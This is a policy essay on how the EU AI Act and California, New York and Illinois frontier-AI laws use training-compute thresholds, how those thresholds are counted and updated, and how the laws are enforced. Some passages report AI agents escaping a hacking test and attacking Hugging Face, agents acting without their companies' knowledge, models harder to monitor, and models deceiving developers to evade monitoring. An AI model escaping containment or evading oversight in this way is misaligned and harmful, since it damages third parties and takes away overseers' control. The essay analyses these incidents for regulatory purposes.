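A developer may never sell its strongest model and may instead use it to write code or help build the next one. The Act is unclear about whether any duties apply to such a model.

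The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A separate clause excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On this reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use is out of scope, however many FLOP it was trained with.

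A recital, however, supports covering some in-house models. It says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. But a recital can only guide a court in reading the articles. It can't create a duty that they lack, and the definition's plain exclusion of research makes the argument for covering in-house models much weaker.

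Andrš starts from a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act doesn't cover such incidents at all.

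The official's position is sensible as policy but awkward as law, because it makes the duties begin with the accident, while evaluating and securing a model are meant to happen beforehand. A regulator who relied on it could punish a failure to report an escape much more easily than a failure to prevent one. Compute thresholds don't settle the dispute, since OpenAI's models are surely above 10^25 and the disagreement is about when the duties start.

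### Where the number came from

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it concentrated on uses of AI, such as scoring job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the proposal was still before the Parliament and the member states. The Parliament wanted rules for all the large models behind such products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties and preferred codes of conduct. The December compromise placed light duties on providers of all general-purpose models and heavy duties on providers of a few, so the negotiators needed a way to decide which models would carry the heavy duties.

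Compute was a measure that a provider could calculate. The Commission explained that 10^25 covered the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The negotiators set the threshold just below the best model of the day and did not claim that danger begins there.

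A year later the Commission estimated, in its questions and answers, that a training run at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, several times Heim and Koessler's figure for chip rental alone. It also said it might raise or lower the threshold, or add others, to keep singling out the most advanced models. The legislators called compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and described 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as methods and hardware improved.

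### The dispute over moving it

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds, and adding benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, but leaves the Commission to judge when that is. The Commission could do this without new legislation, though the Parliament and the member states would normally have three months to object before an act took effect.

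The paragraph mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but these could justify either raising or lowering it. Better hardware makes a training run of 10^25 operations cheaper, so more companies pass the threshold, and a legislator who wants to catch only the leaders should raise it. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, so a legislator worried about a specific ability, such as giving competent help with a nerve agent, should lower it. In Toner's terms, the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities sets a frontier target. The harms that the Commission lists are closer to fixed-capability targets, because they don't become more acceptable when somebody else has a stronger model.

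As early as February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that the French model Mistral Large 2 had passed 10^25, as had models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks and now works on AI safety, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest the classification, but only in exceptional cases, and they must prove their case. A broader mechanism would let the Commission keep the threshold fairly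 low, and so miss fewer dangerous models, while making it easier for providers of harmless models to avoid the classification. However, the regulator would have more cases to judge.

The Commission intended to brief the member states on its plans in September 2025, at a meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act. It also preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider package for simplifying EU digital law.

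In February 2026, the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, based on the same internal document that postponed the designation criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The simplification package then amended other parts of the AI Act, but Article 51 still has 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, with no amendment marked.

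No delegated act seems to have followed. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that the AI Board reviewed technological developments at its meeting of 18 November 2026, but mentions no decision on the threshold.

For catastrophic risk, keeping the threshold at 10^25 is safer than raising it without finishing the criteria for designation, as long as the regulator can handle the number of models covered. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption, and the Commission could reach it only by designation, a tool it has apparently never used. Keeping the current threshold mostly burdens companies well behind the frontier, which must prepare evaluations and incident reports for models that rivals overtook long ago.

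### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties carried no penalties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market or order its withdrawal or recall, though withdrawal or recall has little effect on weights already on thousands of computers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

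On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information, which do not imply a violation. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was more complicated than its title suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The classification therefore already affects what a company has to answer. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them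 Chinese.

The Hugging Face attack and similar escapes at Anthropic then became the priority. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

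Some newspapers called this an investigation, though Virkkunen described requests for information as the first stage, which investigations could follow. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction, and neither has been reported since.

In November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. A company that underestimates its FLOP, by mistake or on purpose, may never submit the first notification and so never enter the procedure.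 Unless the Commission can identify such models itself, it may again have to learn about them from the press.

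## The 10^26 line in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. This threshold is more rigid than the European one, because a developer can't get an exemption by arguing that a model above it is harmless, and state officials can't extend the law to a model below it. The states soften the threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, which reserves most of the duties for large companies.

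### Where the states got the number

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, how they protected the weights, and what adversarial testing had found. Counting integer operations keeps developers from avoiding the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was also to update regularly.

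President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. By then, California legislators had already borrowed its threshold for their bill SB 1047, and the law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out the match. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster (machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second) also matches the order's. Three state laws now use the order's interim figure to determine whom they cover.

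### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (State of California, 2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning exceeded lower limits. The bill had no revenue test, so anyone who trained a covered model had all the duties.

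Some of those duties would have begun before training. The developer would have had to secure the model against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had duties too, such as identifying any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

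The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so it didn't cover weights that other people had already downloaded. The assessment before release did cover later use by others. It required the developer to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm, and the testing procedure had to address what other people might do to the model afterwards. This was probably the most demanding part of the bill for a company planning to publish its weights.

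The cost test would have raised the effective threshold over time, because the bill adjusted the dollar figure for inflation but not for cheaper computation. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Once chips gave twice as much computation per dollar, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26.

SB 1047 also had the strongest updating rule of any of these state texts. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, so it could have lowered the threshold if a model trained with less compute turned out to be dangerous. But it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. At Heim and Koessler's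 price, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $35 million, so lowering the compute threshold to that level would not have covered any more models. At a higher price, the agency would have had a little room to extend coverage.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an earlier version would have covered models above 10^26 and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform comparably. By July 2024 legislators had dropped the performance clause and added the cost test. This made the law easier to apply but removed the only clause that could have covered a near-frontier model trained cheaply.

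### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to base regulation on a model's cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

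Newsom's statement rejects the frontier-concentration view. His remark about false security contradicts the sufficiency claim, that regulating the largest runs is enough. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the first-appearance claim is also in doubt. Newsom gave no example, but the drug-discovery system that proposed toxic molecules supports his point about specialised models.

Another of Newsom's objections fits poorly with this one. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. A law based on those factors would regulate hospitals, banks and employers, but it would do little about somebody who downloads a small biological model and uses it at home to design a toxin, since that person isn't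 deploying anything in a regulated setting.

Critics attacked the reasoning behind the veto. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that AI companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a long blog commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz singled out the veto message's passage on small models. He also argued that restricting uses is hopeless if developers may build unsafe systems, because nobody can enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems.

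The critics are right that a gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law or pass another one. A gap justifies a veto only if the law would make matters worse, for instance by slowing useful research or persuading legislators that the problem was solved. Newsom suggested the bill would do both but gave no evidence. After the veto, California did not regulate models of any size for catastrophic risk.

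He still agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only law might be justified if it rested on "empirical evidence and science". An expert working group then produced a report on frontier AI policy, which the legislature cited when it tried again.

### SB 53 and its two classes of developer

Newsom signed *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but no cost test. SB 1047 would have covered any AI model above the threshold, but SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It therefore excludes specialised models of any size, although Newsom had worried about them.

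The difference in duties probably mattered more. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler recommend such light duties when the measure that triggers them is crude.

In their findings, the legislators wrote that the law should alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A few paragraphs later, they conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require more legislation.

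A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to

- publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company;
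- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from punishing employees in safety roles who report serious dangers.

Only large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from models they use internally. California therefore has an explicit rule for internal models, while it is unclear whether the European law covers them.

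Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2% of revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, or $10 million for a $100 million run, and up to 30% for later ones. A small frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Its main legal risk is that employees can sue if it retaliates against them.

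A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack by the model, or the model's escape from control. An incident is usually reportable only if someone is actually killed or injured. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion. Such an attack would probably be reportable only under the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

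One clause of SB 53 accounts for open-weight models. Like SB 1047, SB 53 disregards harm from information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly available elsewhere. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have counted any model below the threshold as a public source. A frontier developer could have pointed to a free, smaller model that gave the same instructions for a nerve agent and argued that its own contributed nothing new. SB 53 requires the information to be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a frontier developer can't excuse its own model by pointing to a downloadable one, although the developer of the downloadable one may have no duties.

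SB 53 has a weaker updating rule than its predecessor. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. People usually defend compute thresholds on these grounds, so the department will find it hard to recommend a test based on measured capabilities, even if such a test would be a better guide to danger.

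### New York's two versions

New York began with a stricter bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It kept SB 1047's double test of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, and also covered models distilled from a covered model if their compute cost more than $5 million. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train such models, with an exception for academic research. These developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill had no procedure for updating the threshold.

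Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

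The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the original article with a close copy of California's law, including its foundation-model definition, 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. The bill dropped the distillation clause and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (State of New York) now contains the new definitions.

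New York added a few things to the Californian model. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay for the office that administers the law. That office, within the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements by regulation, but its power to write rules does not expressly extend to the definitions. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with any "recommended updates" to the law, which the legislature would have to pass.

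The amendments help companies, since one compliance programme will now largely satisfy two states. New York gave up the most direct protection in its bill, a ban on deploying a model when the risk is unreasonable. Under the amended law, a large developer must describe how it decides whether to deploy and can face a fine for departing from its own framework, but the state sets no minimum standard for the decision.

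### Illinois and the shared definition

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law again uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits of their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the risk framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

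Each year a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

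Such an audit checks whether a company has followed the law's procedures and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. Only large frontier developers need an audit, so a company that claims to have stayed below 10^26 doesn't get one. None of the three laws expressly requires anyone to report a FLOP count. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and could ask for compute figures on the form, but a developer that thinks it falls below the line doesn't have to file.

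Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers release advanced models nationwide. That seems right for the companies covered. Because the definitions match, though, a company that falls outside one law falls outside all of them. Changing the threshold everywhere would also take three legislatures, on three timetables, as Illinois's first recommendations aren't due until January 2029. (South Korea uses the same number. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.)

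| Text | Model test | Developer test | Main duties | Changing the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 and over $100M in compute, or a large enough fine-tune of such a model | None beyond training the model | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Agency resets the compute figures every year |
| RAISE Act as passed, New York (2025, replaced) | Over 10^26 and over $100M in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5M | Over $100M in total compute for frontier models | Safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports | No procedure |
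| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Foundation model over 10^26 | Over $500M in annual revenue for the full duties | Published risk framework, risk assessments, incident reports | Yearly recommendations by January 2027; legislature decides |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Yearly recommendations from 2028; legislature decides |
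| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly audit | Yearly recommendations by January 2029; legislature decides |

### Two developers who escape

Suppose a start-up with wealthy investors and $20 million in revenue trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the run costs about $140 million. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the start-up would have had every duty because it spent more than $100 million on compute. Under the laws that replaced them, it is a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. It has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to test for catastrophic risk, write a framework or hire an auditor, and it can publish the weights.

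The revenue test is supposed to protect small companies, but it also protects this start-up, which spent $140 million on a single training run. The test measures sales, and an AI laboratory can raise a lot of money years before it sells much. The rule on affiliates closes part of the gap, because a subsidiary has to count its parent's revenue, but it doesn't help when a rich company holds a minority stake without control. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the start-up's revenue jumps to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028.

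A company with $5 billion in revenue could train an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for about $35 million. The run would be five times the European threshold, so the company would normally have the systemic-risk duties in the EU. If it had never trained anything bigger, it would have no duties under any of the three state laws. Even if its own testers found that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon, it could publish the weights without telling California, New York or Illinois.

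If the company also had a different model above 10^26, it would be a large frontier developer, but its framework and risk assessments would have to cover only the bigger model. California encourages such a company to report incidents involving its smaller models but does not require it to. SB 53's whistleblower protections do cover those models, because that part of the law refers to foundation models in general. An employee who believed that the 5 × 10^25 model was dangerous could report it to the state's attorney general, even though the company did not have to.

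Even the original RAISE Act might have missed the smaller model. If the company had distilled it from a covered model, its $35 million cost would have exceeded the $5 million threshold, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The company would have been exempt until its third $35 million model. The performance clause in the early version of SB 1047 could have covered the first one if it performed about as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. More models of this size will meet that condition as methods improve.

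## Which computation counts: fine-tuning, distillation and use

The start-up and the larger company in these examples have known FLOP totals, but real developers have to calculate theirs, and the result depends on what they include. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, covers only pre-training. The European Commission has published several pages of counting rules, while the American states put theirs in a single sentence.

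### What the European total includes

The AI Act's presumption refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under a recital, this covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned the recital into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute used to update the parameters directly, as in reinforcement learning.

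Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generated. Producing it involves only running a model, but the Commission counts that computation if the data isn't publicly accessible. The count includes discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to include the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Compute for public synthetic data doesn't count, since a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

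The Commission leaves out evaluations and adversarial testing, which don't improve the model. It also leaves out experiments that contribute only through what the staff learned from them, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. An imaginary model shows how much this matters:

| Computation | FLOP | In the European total? |
|---|---|---|
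| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, used and discarded | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Evaluations | 2 × 10^23 | No |
| Failed experiments | 5 × 10^24 | No |

The company used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 1.05 × 10^25 counts. That puts its model just above the threshold, although the pre-training run alone was 20% below it.

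The Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters toward the lower threshold of 10^23, which indicates that a model is general-purpose. Computation used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts toward the systemic-risk presumption but not the general-purpose classification.

A provider can estimate the total from the model's architecture, with the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, or from the hardware:

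FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

The Commission applies the hardware formula to an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips and, assuming 50% utilisation, gets about 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's figure of 5,300 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks is for chips running at full speed. At 50% utilisation, it would take about 10,600 chips to do the job in the same ten weeks.

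The provider's estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, but a notification must give it to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the method has. An advance estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be within the permitted error for a model that ends up above the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission therefore expects providers whose estimates are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute and to notify it if the total later exceeds the threshold.

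That monitoring continues after release. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and the provider's later changes to it don't create a new model. A company that keeps improving one base model for two years could therefore cross the threshold without starting another large run.

### The one-third rule

Compute is counted differently when someone other than the original developer does the later training, as often happens with open-weight models. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

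For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model further would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission, but a hospital that used 10^22 FLOP to adapt it to medical records would not. The new provider's basic documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes.

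Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For any model trained with more compute than the threshold, this is less than a third of the model's actual training compute, so a modifier without the figure reaches the cutoff with less compute.

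The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. With a fixed amount, people could change small models drastically without becoming providers, but would become providers by making modest changes to large ones.

A provider that starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to train them. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3.5 × 10^24, it passes the one-third mark and becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. This partly addresses Anderljung and colleagues' worry about someone training an open model past a threshold, but only when the addition is large.

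Most modifications add little compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It also mentions a method that greatly improved results on practical tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of pre-training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

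The one-third threshold is therefore a reasonable way to spare ordinary users of open models, but it measures danger poorly. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing harmful requests takes very little compute and may change its systemic risk more than a large amount of extra general training would. The Commission explains that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what a modification above the threshold will do, which seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The original developer of an open-weight model would then have to assume in its risk assessment that somebody will remove the refusals.

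### One sentence in the American laws

California adds up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The amended RAISE Act uses almost the same wording, and the New York State Senate's text includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

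Neither law requires a modification to use a minimum share of the original model's training compute. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model under both laws. The added compute is 22% of the original, so the company would not become a provider under the European guidelines.

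It's less clear whether the company is a frontier developer. New York's definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If that means the person's own computation, the company isn't covered, since it used only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute used to train the original weights also counts, a hobbyist who briefly fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might be a frontier developer too. The legislators surely didn't intend that, but a reading that excludes the hobbyist makes it harder to include the company.

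SB 1047 would have protected hobbyists by setting a minimum amount of compute for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and started from a model that was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos noticed that fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations would apparently not have counted, however much compute it took. SB 53 closes this gap by counting training and fine-tuning compute toward a single total, but it has no minimum to protect small modifiers.

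The state laws also don't mention synthetic data. The 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of the imaginary model's pre-training and reinforcement learning would clearly count under them, but it is arguable whether computation used to generate data is part of "the original training run".

### Post-training

European and American rules therefore both count post-training when the original developer does it. But they count every operation equally, although some raise capability much more than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved far more at mathematics through reinforcement learning than it would have through a fifth more pre-training, which would have taken about the same compute.

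OpenAI's models are a larger example. Epoch AI analyzed them in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, published in September 2025. GPT-4.5, released that February, was mainly an attempt to improve a model by making the pre-training run much larger. By then developers had learned that extra compute improved models more when used for post-training. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably built GPT-5 by putting much more post-training into a smaller base model, which it could also release sooner. This is an estimate, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

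If OpenAI's experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more computation than GPT-4.5, but the European count leaves most of them out. Under that count, GPT-5 probably has the lower total, although it is the stronger model. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its successor.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training had grown quickly from a small base, and once it took up a substantial part of the compute budget, further growth would raise the total. If that's right, compute and capability will rise together again, but a given amount of training compute will produce a more capable model than before. No reliable FLOP figure exists for OpenAI's later models, so outsiders can't yet check the forecast.

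President Biden's executive order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several, because that is roughly the point at which a model gains new general capabilities. They didn't want to count all fine-tuning because no regulator could follow the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models listed on the Hugging Face website.

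They get the figure from a scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for an improvement of 2%, large enough to be reliable. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, the compute required is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than before. But this treats the whole loss as if it fell with compute, when only the part above the curve's floor does. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues used, the part above the floor at 10^25 FLOP is 0.143 out of a total of 1.84. An extra 14.4% of compute then lowers the total loss by about 0.16%. A 2% improvement would take roughly seven times the compute.

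The derivation doesn't show that new capabilities begin at 15%. A legislator could still choose that number for convenience, and it may be better than the Commission's threshold of a third. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's would count under the 15% rule, but a company that did the same training on somebody else's model would not become its provider under the Commission's rule.

However, as post-training becomes more efficient, a growing number of significant changes fall below any minimum share. A rule with no minimum avoids this but applies to thousands of people who are only adapting a model to their own work.

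### Computation spent at the time of use

A developer can also improve results without changing the model. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens to work through a problem before it answers, and software can run a model many times and select the best answer. Both methods use inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model, and no current threshold counts it except when it produces training data.

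The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference at deployment could derail regulation by training compute. Training-compute thresholds rest on the assumption that training fixes a model's capability. If capability depends on how much computation a user devotes to each answer, the same model can be harmless with little computation and dangerous with more, even though its training compute is the same.

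Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1 million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could give answers comparable to those of a model trained with 10^26, though only within limits and only for tasks where extra attempts help.

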